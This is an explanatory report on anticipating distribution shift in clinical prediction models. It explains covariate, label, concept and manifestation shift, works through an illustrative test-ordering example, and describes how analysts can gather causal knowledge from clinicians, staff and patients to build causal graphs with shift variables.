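# Using expert knowledge of how data arise to anticipate distribution shift in predictive models

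## Why can the training data not say what will change?

A predictive model is a rule that uses recorded facts about a case to estimate something nobody has observed yet. A hospital might use one to estimate the chance that a patient has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from the patient's age, pulse and blood results. To build the rule, analysts collect past cases that include both these inputs and the outcome (sepsis or no sepsis), and a computer searches for the rule that fits those cases best. These cases are the training data. By convention, X stands for the inputs and Y for the outcome, which machine-learning researchers also call the label. Data without outcomes are unlabelled.

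The joint distribution of X and Y, written P(X, Y), gives the probability of every combination of inputs and outcome. A model that does well on the training hospital's patients should keep doing well as long as new patients come from the same joint distribution. Distribution shift, also called dataset shift or data shift, is a difference between the joint distribution in training and in use.

In *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023) trace the problem in medicine back to 1961, when Homer Warner built the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease and it failed on data from elsewhere. Bruce and Yarnall later found similar failures in data from three sites and attributed them to differences in the conditional probabilities. Lasko and colleagues define a "site" as a place at a particular time, so a model can fail to carry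 over from one year to the next inside a single hospital.

The data-generating process is everything that produces the recorded data, and it determines their joint distribution. It includes the patients, what doctors do to them, and how staff select, measure and code what goes into the record. Training data reflect that process under the conditions when they were collected. If the laboratory buys a new analyser next spring, or a new guideline recommends testing everyone over 60, nothing in last year's records will indicate the change. The clinicians, laboratory managers and engineers who run the process may well know about it in advance, and methods exist for using their knowledge.

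Even after inputs from the new setting start coming in, an analyst can often tell from them that something has changed but not what.

### The four basic shifts

The joint distribution splits into two factors, and it does so in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X) = P(Y) × P(X | Y)

Here P(Y | X) is the probability of the outcome given the inputs, and P(X | Y) is the probability of the inputs given the outcome. If one factor changes while the factor paired with it stays fixed, the result is one of four basic shifts. The examples in this table come from *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026).

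| Shift | What changes | What stays fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X) | P(Y given X) | A model built on younger patients meets an older population |
| Concept shift | P(Y given X) | P(X) | A revised treatment protocol changes how patients with given features fare |
| Label shift | P(Y) | P(X given Y) | Disease rates differ between hospitals, but the symptoms are the same |
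| Manifestation shift | P(X given Y) | P(Y) | Different imaging equipment gives a different picture of the same disease |

Papers name these shifts differently. Butler and colleagues call the fourth one "anti-causal features shift". The term "manifestation shift" comes from *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020), which reserves it for changes in how a disease shows in the body and classes a new scanner as "acquisition shift". *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* (Wan, Caffo and Vedula, 2022) counts any change in P(X) as covariate shift, even if P(Y|X) changes too. Requiring the other factor to stay fixed matters, though, because that factor is the part of the old data an analyst can still rely on. Several factors often change at once, and Butler and colleagues think such joint shifts are more common than not in healthcare.

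### Causal graphs and shift variables

The four shifts describe how the probabilities changed, but not what happened in the hospital. A causal graph can show this. It is a diagram of variables connected by arrows, without cycles, in which an arrow from A to B means that A directly affects B. Castro and colleagues explain that forcing A to different values would then change the likelihood of B while everything else stayed constant. The arrows into a variable represent a mechanism, the part of the data-generating process that determines how the variable depends on its direct causes. A shift variable is an extra node, usually drawn as a square, that represents the setting, such as the hospital or year the data come from. It points to each mechanism that someone expects to differ between settings.

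Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, give an example about diagnosing lung cancer. Lung cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves it. Smoking raises the risk of both lung cancer and heart disease, so doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers. The effect of cancer or aspirin on chest pain should be the same everywhere, but prescribing habits will differ between hospitals. In the graph of these relationships, the shift variable therefore points only at aspirin. Analysts can also use such a graph to work out which predictions will still hold if prescribing changes.

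The causal direction between inputs and outcome affects which basic shift is plausible. According to *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025), covariate shift fits settings where the inputs cause the outcome, and label shift fits settings where the outcome causes the inputs.

### A hospital that orders more tests

Doctors order a test because they suspect something, so the order itself carries information, whatever the result. *Preserving Informative Presence* (Sim, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) measured this in 6,039 patient encounters at a Korean hospital. A lactate result was missing from more than 80% of the encounters that passed without incident, but from about 7% of those that ended in an unplanned transfer to intensive care, a cardiac arrest or death. The paper then compared a model built on age and five vital signs with one that also included whether doctors had ordered laboratory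 tests, but not the results. Adding this information slightly raised the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who deteriorates above a random patient who does not, from 0.831 to 0.849. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber) examined 272 common laboratory tests among 669,452 patients of two Boston hospitals. For 233 of the tests, the presence of an order alone was associated with a difference in the odds of surviving three years.

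A model that uses this signal depends on local doctors' test-ordering habits. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) illustrates the danger with a model that predicts disease from a patient's age, whether a doctor ordered a certain test, and the result. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) contains an earlier version about sepsis. The example below simplifies the 2022 example by using only the order, O, as input, and all its numbers are fictitious.

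At the training hospital, 20% of patients have the disease Y. Doctors order the test for 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones. Out of 1,000 patients, 160 of the 200 who are sick and 160 of the 800 who are healthy get the test. So 320 patients, or 32%, are tested, and half of them are sick. Of the 680 who are not tested, 40 are sick, or about 6%. The best model that uses only O therefore gives tested patients a 50% chance of disease and untested patients a 6% chance.

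A new hospital now starts using the model. No diagnoses have come back yet, but the order records show that 50% of patients there get the test.

Perhaps more people are ill, and doctors order the test exactly as they did at the training hospital. If prevalence has risen to p, then 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.5, so 0.6p = 0.3 and p = 0.5. Out of 1,000 patients, 500 are sick and 400 of them get the test, while 100 of the 500 healthy patients get it. Of the 500 tested patients, 400 are sick, which is 80%.

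Or perhaps the hospital tests more healthy people. Prevalence is still 20% and doctors still test 80% of the sick, so 160 tests per 1,000 patients go to the sick. The other 340 tests must have gone to the 800 healthy patients, a rate of 42.5%. Now only 160 of the 500 tested patients, or 32%, are sick.

| Per 1,000 patients | Training hospital | New hospital, more illness | New hospital, wider testing |
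|---|---|---|---|
| Sick | 200 | 500 | 200 |
| Sick and tested | 160 | 400 | 160 |
| Healthy and tested | 160 | 100 | 340 |
| All tested | 320 | 500 | 500 |
| Share of the tested who are sick | 50% | 80% | 32% |
| Share of the untested who are sick | 6% | 20% | 8% |

The model's estimate of 50% is far too low if illness has risen and far too high if testing has widened. An analyst who wrongly assumes that illness has risen, and raises the estimate to 80% at a hospital with wider testing, makes it less accurate.

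The causal graph has one arrow, from Y to O. Of the four shifts, more illness is a label shift, because the shift variable points at Y, and wider testing is a manifestation shift, because it points at O. An analyst who assumed covariate shift would keep the 50% unchanged and be wrong in either case. For that figure to hold, prevalence would have to be about 28%, with doctors testing about 89% of the sick and 35% of the healthy, and nobody has a reason to expect those changes to coincide.

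The ambiguity arises because prevalence, the testing rate among the sick and the testing rate among the healthy are three unknowns, and the order records give one equation relating them. Ten times as many records would only make the 50% figure more precise.

A real hospital would also have the test results, which would help because abnormal results should be much more common if 80% of tested patients are sick than if 32% are. But using them replaces one assumption about how the data arise with another, that sick patients' results look the way they did at the old hospital. A different analyser or milder cases would make that assumption false.

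A doctor at the new hospital could probably tell the analyst quickly whether the test was added to the routine admission panel last spring or whether the region is having an outbreak. Local staff may also know of other influences on testing. Testing in US emergency departments differs by patients' race and insurance status, according to *Predicting Laboratory Test Ordering in Emergency Departments*, so a testing rate reflects more than how ill the patients are.

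### How far unlabelled data can go

The hospital example is one case of a general result. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) consider an analyst who knows the old joint distribution and the new distribution of inputs perfectly. They prove that, with no restriction on the classifier, the analyst can work out its accuracy in the new setting if and only if the assumptions about the shift leave a single possible P(Y | X). In their example, there is one numerical input and two classes, each with its own bell curve of values, and the two curves mix in different proportions in the new setting. Either label shift or covariate shift could produce that mixture, but any given classifier's error rate differs between the two, so a method that estimates the error correctly under one must get it wrong under the other.

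The same paper offers a method for estimating accuracy from unlabelled data, and its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods on a range of image and language benchmarks. An assumption about the shift can be good even if it is unstated. The proof implies only that the analyst cannot check it with the available data.

In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) find a similar limit for models that return several plausible labels instead of one. Even unlimited unlabelled data can leave two possibilities that call for different sets of labels, and telling them apart takes outcomes from the new setting. This result concerns shifts of any kind, so it does not apply if an analyst can justify a narrower assumption such as label shift. But narrower assumptions are not always enough. *Conformal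 Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift* (2026) considers only shifts of one mathematical form, and even then different joint shifts can produce exactly the same inputs. An algorithm with a built-in preference, such as for small shifts, will still return an answer, but the preference does not supply the missing information. Castro and colleagues remark that without any assumptions about the change, learning from the training set is arguably pointless, because the model may perform arbitrarily badly.

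Training data from several hospitals help somewhat, since analysts can look for patterns that hold in all of them. But *I-SPEC* (2020) points out that developers still do not know under which kinds of change these patterns will continue to hold. A pattern might hold when the imaging equipment changes but not when the imaging protocol does.

### One signature, several causes

The ambiguity matters because different causes call for different remedies. Butler and colleagues describe a fictional sepsis model that loses its accuracy at a second hospital. The inputs there have a different distribution, so the analysts apply the standard correction for covariate shift, giving more weight to the original patients who resemble the new hospital's patients. Accuracy barely improves, because the two hospitals use different monitoring equipment and the same patient would produce different readings at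 each. The right remedy was to calibrate the measurements.

In *Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders*, Ren, Yoon and colleagues (2025) built models at four hospitals of one Boston health system to predict which psychiatric patients would be readmitted within 30 days. They scored the models by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of readmissions a model catches with the share of its alarms that are right. The average was 0.661 at a model's own hospital and 0.616 at the others. The mix of patients differed between hospitals, so the team reweighted for covariate shift, but performance did not improve. This may be because such reweighting assumes that P(Y | X) is the same everywhere, and here it evidently was not. In the fitted models, a longer stay went with a lower chance of readmission at Massachusetts General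 Hospital and a higher chance at two of the other hospitals. The study does not establish why. Weak predictors were also part of the problem, since at three of the four hospitals the simpler models did little better than chance on their own patients.

*Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping* (2026) examines a model that sorts breast tumours into subtypes when a new cohort's annotation standard leaves out one of them. The statistical procedures tested did not detect the omission, and the correction had to come from the cohort's documentation. Wan and colleagues similarly say that a disease may work differently in a new population without leaving a detectable trace in the data, and that recognising the difference takes clinical knowledge.

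### Anticipating and reacting

Anticipating a shift means preparing the model before data from the new setting arrive, whereas reacting means correcting it afterwards. *Counterfactual Normalization* (2018) calls these approaches proactive and reactive, and notes that reactive methods typically need representative unlabelled samples from the new setting.

When outcomes come back quickly, reacting can be easy. In the hospital example, confirmed diagnoses for a random 20 of the tested patients would be nearly enough to tell whether illness has risen or testing has widened. About 16 of the 20 should be sick in the first case, and about 6 in the second. Reacting without individual diagnoses is harder. If an analyst already knows that only prevalence has changed, a simple adjustment with the new prevalence is enough, but Wan and colleagues warn that an accurate figure for it is hard to get in clinical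 practice.

Sometimes anticipating a shift is the only option. A developer whose model will go to many hospitals has no data from most of them, and Subbaswamy and colleagues argue that the developer must then plan for settings that nobody has yet specified. A hospital that will change its testing protocol next month also has no data on the new protocol, because no patient has yet been tested under it.

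Slow outcomes create a related problem. Butler and colleagues describe a model that predicts whether a patient's dementia will be severe in two years, with a prescription for the drug donepezil among its inputs. A cautious clinic prescribes donepezil only when symptoms are already advanced, so a prescription there predicts severe dementia. Other clinics prescribe it at the first signs. A model trained at the cautious clinic would rate those early cases as high risk, and the error would not be detectable until their outcomes were known two years later. A new clinic's prescribing rate would be visible at once, but like the 50% testing rate, it would be ambiguous, because more prescriptions could mean sicker patients or doctors who prescribe more readily.

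Anticipating shift also has a drawback, because somebody has to specify in advance what may change. Butler and colleagues concede that causal graphs of real systems are often wrong or incomplete. For example, if nobody mentions the new analyser, the graph will have no shift variable pointing at it.

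## Who should be asked, and about what?

To hear about a new laboratory analyser before it arrives, an analyst has to ask someone who works in the laboratory about equipment. Asking whether P(X | Y) will change would probably get no useful answer, since few laboratory managers think in those terms. Butler and colleagues take a more practical approach, grouping shifts by where they come from in healthcare: the population; the way hospitals treat, select and measure patients; and the definitions behind the records. The groups overlap and do not cover everything, but they help an analyst decide whom to ask.

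### Changes in the population

Patients in the new setting may differ in age, sex, ethnicity or wealth, or in how common and severe their disease is. Hospital patients are usually sicker than those who visit a general practitioner (GP), and a GP has often already referred them for specialist care. A model built on hospital admissions may therefore give the wrong probabilities in general practice, where patients tend to be at an earlier stage of disease. During the COVID-19 pandemic, users of one widely used sepsis alert had to switch it off because it could not adapt to changing patient demographics, according to *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma*.

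Hospital clinicians and the GPs who refer patients to them can describe such changes. Public health staff may know about an outbreak before it shows in the hospital's records.

### Changes in treatment, selection and measurement

Butler and colleagues group these under "exposure, selection and observation". Measurement is the simplest case. A model may be trained on body mass index measured in a clinic and then used with less accurate figures that patients report themselves. Scores on the Glasgow coma scale, a subjective measure of consciousness, can vary with who does the assessment. A software update can affect an imaging system. Nurses, radiographers and laboratory staff know about these differences because they take the measurements.

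Better diagnosis can also change the data without changing anyone's health. A more sensitive scan may find that cancer has spread in patients whom doctors would previously have classed as early-stage. Moving these patients to the late-stage group can raise average survival in both groups, even though nobody lives longer. This is called the Will Rogers phenomenon.

Selection is harder to notice. Butler and colleagues describe a model that uses severe asthma, among other inputs, to predict readmission for heart failure. The two conditions are unrelated in the general population, but either can get a person admitted. In a simplified example with made-up numbers, out of 1,000 people, 100 have severe heart failure, 100 have severe asthma, and 10 of them have both. A hospital that admits only people with at least one of these conditions has 190 patients. All 90 patients without asthma have heart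 failure, but only 10 of the 100 with asthma do, so asthma seems to protect against heart failure. A hospital that admitted all 1,000 people would find heart failure in 10% of patients, whether or not they had asthma.

The managers who set the first hospital's admission policy could explain the problem. No one could detect it from the hospital's records, because they leave out everyone the hospital turned away.

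### Changes in definitions

Sometimes the words in the record change meaning while the patients, treatment and equipment stay the same. The Sepsis-3 criteria replaced the signs of inflammation used in Sepsis-2 with signs of organ dysfunction, so a different set of patients now counts as having sepsis. COVID-19 had no code in ICD-10, the international classification of diseases, until April 2020. Hospitals recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome, and a model trained on those records would have classified COVID-19 as one of these existing conditions.

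Clinical coders, who translate doctors' notes into standard codes, are the obvious people to ask about models built on health records. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* lists coding conventions and documentation habits among the causes of shift in these models. For genetic data, it lists changes in sequencing platforms and reference annotations, which laboratory staff would know about.

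### The same record, seen by different people

In the hospital example, 32% of patients had an order for the test at the training hospital and 50% had one at the new hospital. The increase could come from more illness (a change in the population), wider testing (a change in care), or a change in recording. Suppose illness and testing are the same as at the training hospital, but the new hospital's software also logs orders that it suggested and no doctor approved. It logs these orders for 180 of the 680 untested patients, regardless of their health, and about 11 of those 180 are sick. The records now show 500 patients with an order, of whom about 171, or 34%, are sick.

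That is very close to the 32% under wider testing, so a few dozen confirmed diagnoses would not be enough to distinguish the two cases. But if a data engineer removes the false orders, the model's original estimate of 50% becomes correct again, whereas under wider testing it stays wrong. A doctor who knows nothing about the software might truthfully say that nothing has changed.

Wan and colleagues similarly note that a shift in the inputs may come from a new way of measuring them or from new eligibility criteria that bring in patients with milder or more severe disease. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) separates the process that produces the true values from "data materialization", the process that records them. It uses "data-generating process" only for the first, more narrowly than this report does. Clinicians mostly know about the true values, while engineers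 mostly know how the system records them.

Companies divide this knowledge among teams as well. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes a firm that predicts which customers will leave and sends them promotions. Data engineers maintain the pipeline that turns activity logs into inputs, so they would know about an error that makes customers look less active than they are. Machine-learning engineers know which version of the model is running. Business managers decide whom to contact, and a change in that policy alters which customers the firm's second model ranks promotions for. Data scientists usually keep track of outside events such as holidays and service outages. The example is illustrative, but practitioners quoted in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) turn to business analysts to explain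 shifts.

Written procedures cover only part of what these people know. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) distinguishes written procedures from tacit knowledge of things like informal workarounds, incentives and time pressure, which analysts typically have to learn by talking to people. For example, a hospital's protocol might require the test for every admission, while the night staff skip it when they are busy.

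### What patients and communities add

Patients know why people seek, delay or avoid care, and those decisions affect who appears in the data. *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics* (Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2020) discusses a widely used algorithm meant to find patients with complex health needs. Its developers used past spending on care as a stand-in for need. Black patients in the United States had spent less because they faced barriers to care, so the algorithm tended to underestimate their risk. Martin and colleagues think that involving Black patients in defining the problem would probably have prevented this, which is plausible but unproven.

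One proposal is community-based system dynamics, in which people who live with a problem help to build a model of it. Unlike the causal graphs described earlier, these models allow loops. They also represent quantities that build up or drain away over time, such as the number of people waiting for treatment.

Kuhlberg, Headen and colleagues (2020), in *Advancing Community Engaged Approaches to Identifying Structural Drivers of Racial Bias*, describe a project of this kind on algorithms that help diagnose disease. Eight people from fields including public health, education and technology each joined at least one of the monthly video calls. The organisers had planned to study the algorithm's accuracy, but the participants chose to study the share of people with a condition who get effective treatment. The participants also pointed out that false alarms and missed cases may do different kinds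 of harm, and the organisers revised the model to track missed cases separately.

Their main contribution was to add trust and memory. In the resulting model, a missed diagnosis can lead to a death, people remember the death and trust medicine less, and fewer of them come for screening, which leaves less data for training the algorithm. People in the model take twice as long to forget a death as a good experience, an assumption based on the participants' own experience. Eight volunteers cannot establish how strong such an effect is, but they identified a reason why the people in a screening dataset might change even if the disease, the test and the hospital's policy all stayed the same.

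Other projects have used patients' accounts to build causal models, though for purposes other than anticipating shift. In *Building causal models in pain research*, the team compared graphs drawn from researchers, people living with pain and the literature, then asked the researchers to consider the factors missing from their own graph. *Shared community perspectives on how gender shapes coronary heart disease healthcare* describes Australian workshops in which participants mapped what influences diagnosis and care. Those influences would matter to any model that predicts a recorded diagnosis. In *Reflection on modern methods*, Rodrigues and colleagues (2022) brought together patients, health professionals, researchers, commissioners and industry representatives to draw graphs of online consultations in England.

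Community members may also notice things that trained outsiders miss. *What Makes An Expert?* (Díaz and Smith, 2024) cites a comparison in which social work students and community members labelled tweets that might predict violence. The community members recognised details of gang interactions that the students did not, although it is unclear whether this would have improved a model.

### Published questions, and how researchers use experts

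*Domain Knowledge Elicitation for Data Curation to Promote Trustworthiness in Artificial Intelligence* (Clemens-Sewall, Rafkin and Cervantes, 2024) lists twelve questions for data scientists to ask experts. Four are about the task and how people do it now. Five are about the data, including what a missing value means and how the measuring technology might distort a value. The last three are about how the setting where the model will be used differs from the data. One is whether every likely input resembles something in the dataset. For example, a model trained on images from tropical seas would have no training examples of sea ice.

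They advise data scientists to prepare by calculating the range of each input and the pattern of missing values, so that the expert has something specific to react to. They also warn that experts can probably comment only on inputs with a clear meaning, such as age, and not on the abstract numbers that a neural network produces from an image.

However, none of the twelve questions on the list is directly about whether the outcome will become more or less common, so an interviewer who followed the list at the new hospital might never hear about an outbreak. The "label shift" question is about whether the same inputs would have a different correct label in the new setting, which is closer to what Butler and colleagues call concept shift.

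In *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data*, Groh (2022) uses "context shift" to mean meaningful changes in how people create, collect and curate data, and regards distribution shift as a symptom of these changes. Groh suggests three responses: using human intuition and expert knowledge to find where models fail, testing models on a continuing supply of new datasets, and being clear about a model's limits. Questions for experts include who appears in the data, who labelled them, when and where they were collected, and what incentives influenced their collection. Most of these questions are about existing data, so the interviewer also has to ask what will change.

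Researchers seldom report consulting experts this systematically. *A Survey of Domain Knowledge Elicitation in Applied Machine Learning* (Kerrigan, Hullman and Bertini, 2021) covers 28 papers published between 1995 and 2020. It identifies 73 "elicitation paths", or distinct combinations of why researchers consulted experts, what they asked for, how they asked and how they used the answers. Researchers used 28 of these paths to develop the model, 23 to specify the problem, 16 to choose or design inputs and 6 to evaluate the model. The survey's taxonomy of expert knowledge includes labels, causal relationships and the relevance of inputs, but has no category for what experts expect to change.

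For a third of the paths, the papers did not say how the researchers obtained the knowledge. Three-quarters mentioned no check on the answers, such as reading them back to the expert or asking a second expert. Only 5 of the 28 papers mentioned that experts might have cognitive biases, and only one named an established elicitation protocol. Some researchers may have taken more care than they reported.

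In a later review of 112 papers, Díaz and Smith found that 51 gave no explicit criteria for calling someone an expert or a non-expert. Experts often supplied or labelled data, but helped formulate the problem in only 4 instances. The search covered only papers with terms such as "domain expert" in their titles, so the figures may not represent the whole field. Díaz and Smith recommend asking who else has relevant knowledge but lacks formal credentials, and recording why each expert was chosen.

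The *TRIPOD+AI statement*, a reporting guideline for papers on clinical prediction models, asks authors to describe any involvement of patients and the public or to state that there was none. Even so, Parker, Vardoulakis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Participatory AI Considerations for Advancing Racial Health Equity* that developers are creating health AI largely without input from racially minoritised communities.

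### Questions for an interview

This table combines the published lists of questions with the causes of shift described above, and adds a missing question about how common the outcome is.

| Question | Whom to ask | Part of the model it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Will the disease be more or less common, or the patients older or sicker? | Clinicians, GPs, public health staff | The baseline risk, P(Y), and the mix of inputs, P(X) |
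| Who never gets into the data, and will that change? | Admissions managers, patients, community members | Links between variables that selection creates, such as asthma and heart failure |
| Who decides on this test or treatment, and is a new policy coming? | Ward doctors, managers | Inputs that record staff decisions, such as the test order O |
| What device, person or software produces this value, and when will it change? | Laboratory staff, nurses, data engineers | Inputs that are measurements |
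| What does a blank mean? | Nurses, data engineers | The treatment of missing values |
| Would the same patient get the same diagnosis code next year? | Clinical coders, clinicians | The outcome Y that the model learns to predict |
| What happens in practice that the written procedure leaves out? | Front-line staff, patients | Variables and arrows missing from the causal graph |
| What kinds of case will the model meet that the training data lack? | Clinicians at the new site | The range of patients for whom anyone should use the model |

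## How is a causal graph obtained from a group of experts?

Suppose an analyst learns from interviews that the new hospital has added the test to its admission panel and that nobody expects an outbreak. To work out what this means for the model, the analyst also needs to know how illness, doctors' decisions and records affect one another. A causal graph shows these relationships. Several health research teams have published detailed accounts of how they built one with a group of experts.

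### Preparing the participants

Few clinicians or patients have seen a causal graph. *Building causal models in pain research* examines whether thinking skills affect how chronic pain develops. Its eight researchers had half a day of training, a one-hour refresher seven months later and some introductory papers. They had to understand what the graph was for, but did not need the mathematics. Seven people living with chronic pain met separately, so that everyone would feel free to speak, and heard a short explanation in everyday words.

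*Reflection on modern methods* describes a workshop on written online consultations in the English National Health Service. It lasted two and a half hours and had 20 participants, who received a document beforehand and a short presentation on the day. The organisers hoped that participants would draw the arrows themselves in PowerPoint, but people new to causal graphs found this too difficult, so a facilitator in each of three groups drew while the others talked. The organisers recommend two facilitators per group, one to lead the discussion and one to draw.

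Mascaro, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling COVID-19 disease processes by remote elicitation of causal Bayesian networks*, instead began with a web survey of 100 questions. In early 2020, when no large patient datasets were public, they wanted a graph of how COVID-19 progresses inside the body. They sent the survey to specialists partly to gather first opinions and partly to see who was keen enough to join a workshop. They struggled to write questions that were useful to the modellers and that doctors felt able to answer, often because the answer depended on details the question left out. For later workshops they replaced the surveys with background notes, and they found that modellers and doctors understood each other much better in a video call. In total, 35 experts spent 126 hours in seven group workshops and 15 smaller meetings.

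### Listing the variables

The pain researchers first wrote down possible causes individually, on virtual sticky notes, and then discussed them. This order makes it harder for one confident speaker to set the agenda. The researchers merged duplicates, such as "early pain experiences" and "pain exposure during early years", and arranged the remaining causes from early life to the present. To keep the graph readable, they drew related variables such as age, education and first language as one group, although each would still enter the statistical analysis separately.

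Mascaro and colleagues drafted a graph from the literature for the experts to criticise. A draft saves time, but it may lead experts to overlook whatever it leaves out.

*Reflection on modern methods* gives two pieces of advice that are useful for any graph. It recommends choosing specific variables, such as years of schooling instead of "education", and listing variables whether or not anyone has data on them. A graph limited to variables that have data will usually omit the reasons why the data might change.

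Separating a fact from what people believe or record about it also helps. *Urinary tract infections in children* (Ramsay, Mascaro and colleagues, 2022) describes a graph of 29 variables developed with specialists in emergency medicine, infectious diseases, kidney disease and laboratory science. One variable is whether the child really has an infection, which nobody observes directly. Others represent the doctor's suspicion, the urine sample, the laboratory report and the final diagnosis. This lets an analyst represent a change in how a hospital collects urine without implying that infections have become more common.

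### Asking about each arrow

A group can start with no arrows and add them, or start with every possible arrow and remove them. Mascaro and colleagues added arrows, asking for the direct causes and direct effects of one variable at a time. They also asked whether the old direct arrow was still needed whenever someone inserted a new variable between two others.

The pain researchers started from a full graph and removed arrows. They kept an arrow when they were unsure, because removing one requires a stronger assumption than keeping it. Keeping an arrow from A to B allows for an effect of A on B, which could be tiny, whereas removing it rules out any direct effect.

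Starting from a full graph takes time because each pair of variables needs a discussion, and a graph of 29 variables has 406 pairs. The online-consultation workshop planned to go through its arrows this way in half an hour, but the groups spent the session on common causes of online consultation and its outcomes, so the research team had to complete the arrows afterwards.

Ferguson, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence synthesis for constructing directed acyclic graphs (ESC-DAGs)*, built their graph from published studies. They turn each study's conclusion into a small graph, with an arrow from the supposed cause to the outcome and arrows into both from every variable the study adjusted for. Then they put each arrow through a series of checks:

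- Does the cause come before the effect?
- Is the effect plausible?
- Does any theory support it? (A missing theory is not grounds for deleting the arrow.)
- If everyone in the study had one value of the cause, and then everyone had another, would the outcome differ?

The checks are repeated with each arrow reversed, and the arrows that survive from all the studies are combined into one graph. For example, a study of parents' past drinking and adolescents' drinking might adjust for the adolescents' use of other substances, which implies that this use influenced how much their parents drank years earlier. The check on timing replaces that arrow with its reverse.

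The hospital example illustrates the last check. Doctors would order the test for 80% of patients if everyone were sick and for 20% if everyone were healthy. Because these rates differ, the graph needs an arrow from the disease Y to the order O. Ordering the test for everyone would not make anyone ill, so there is no arrow from O to Y.

### Settling disagreements and recording reasons

The organisers of the online-consultation workshop also drew a graph from the literature and compared it with the experts' graph for one of the outcomes. Seven common causes appeared in both. Six more appeared only in the literature graph, including the patient's gender and the waiting time for other kinds of appointment. Another two, the patient's level of English and skill with digital technology, appeared only in the experts' graph. The final graph kept all 15. The organisers emailed the graphs to participants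 for approval but got few replies, so the final version depends heavily on the organisers' interpretation of what participants said.

Some disagreements remain after discussion. Mascaro and colleagues addressed these in one-to-one meetings and noted controversial arrows in their documentation. The immune response was so contentious that they postponed that part of the model. If a group cannot agree, the analyst can keep two or more graphs and check whether the conclusion is the same under each.

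The reasons for each arrow are worth recording because someone will have to revise the graph. Ferguson and colleagues keep a log of every decision to retain, reverse or delete an arrow. For *Central venous catheter infections*, Schults, Wu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 11 doctors and nurses about bloodstream infections from catheters placed in large veins, then held a workshop with 17 people. Their graph has 30 variables, and an accompanying dictionary defines each one and documents the assumption behind each arrow. If a hospital later switches to a different dressing, its staff can look up which arrows involve dressings and why they are there.

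### Checking the graph against cases and data

Mascaro and colleagues checked their graph against typical cases by giving the arrows rough probabilities and seeing whether the graph could reproduce the courses of illness that experts had described. They also held 11 one-to-one meetings to review a workshop's graph, 10 of them with experts who had not helped to make it.

Ramsay and colleagues turned their graph into a working model using data from 431 suspected infections at a children's hospital in Western Australia. In tests that repeatedly held back a tenth of the data, the model predicted whether the laboratory would grow the bacterium *E. coli* from a child's urine with an area under the ROC curve of 0.86. Because all the data came from one hospital, this result does not show how well the model would work at another.

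Good predictions do not prove that the arrows are right either. Data can provide evidence against leaving out an arrow, because doing so implies that two variables are unrelated once certain others are held fixed. But data often cannot determine an arrow's direction. Constantinou, Kitson and Zanga (2024), in *Using GPT-4 to guide causal machine learning*, explain that different graphs can imply the same pattern of relationships, so algorithms that learn graphs from data typically leave some arrows without a direction. In the hospital example, a graph with an arrow from O to Y would fit the training records as well as the correct one.

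### What these graphs leave out

Most of the teams wanted to estimate the effect of something or to design a trial, and this influenced what they included.

| Project | Source of knowledge | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| *Reflection on modern methods* | 20 patients, professionals and others, plus the literature | Estimating effects of online consultation |
| Ferguson and colleagues | Published studies | Estimating effects, shown on adolescent drinking |
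| Ramsay and colleagues | Clinical and laboratory specialists | Helping doctors diagnose infection |
| Mascaro and colleagues | 35 medical experts | Understanding COVID-19, guiding studies and building prediction tools |
| Schults and colleagues | 11 interviews and a 17-person workshop | Designing trials |
| *Building causal models in pain research* | 8 researchers, 7 people with chronic pain, and the literature | Estimating an effect of thinking skills on pain |

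Schults and colleagues left out staffing levels and institutional resources because they had in mind trials that assign treatments to individual patients rather than whole hospitals. That is reasonable for such a trial, but staffing is one of the first things likely to differ when a predictive model moves to another hospital. The online-consultation team also dropped variables, such as how each practice promotes the service, that affect only whether a patient uses it and were unlikely to be in routine data. These probably vary between practices too.

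Mascaro and colleagues omitted age, existing illnesses and vaccination from their graph because their experts thought these factors would change the strength of the arrows but not which arrows exist. That is a good reason to leave them out of a graph of how the disease works. But a change in an arrow's strength is a distribution shift for a predictive model, so anyone reusing the graph for prediction would have to add vaccination.

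### Attaching the shift variables

Prediction under shift therefore needs another round of questions. For each variable in the finished graph, the analyst asks whether the way it depends on its direct causes could differ in another place or at a later time. If so, the analyst draws an arrow from the shift variable to that variable.

According to *External Validity* (2015), leaving out an arrow from the shift variable amounts to assuming that the mechanism is the same in both settings. The paper acknowledges that making such assumptions takes more knowledge than drawing the graph for a single setting. Drawing arrows from the shift variable to every other variable avoids these assumptions, but then the two settings have no mechanism in common and nothing learned in one applies to the other.

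*Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects* (2016) adds two rules. Before the analyst adds the shift variable, the causal graph must be valid in both settings, with the variables occurring in the same order. The analyst should then keep every path from the shift variable to the outcome that neither timing nor expert knowledge can rule out.

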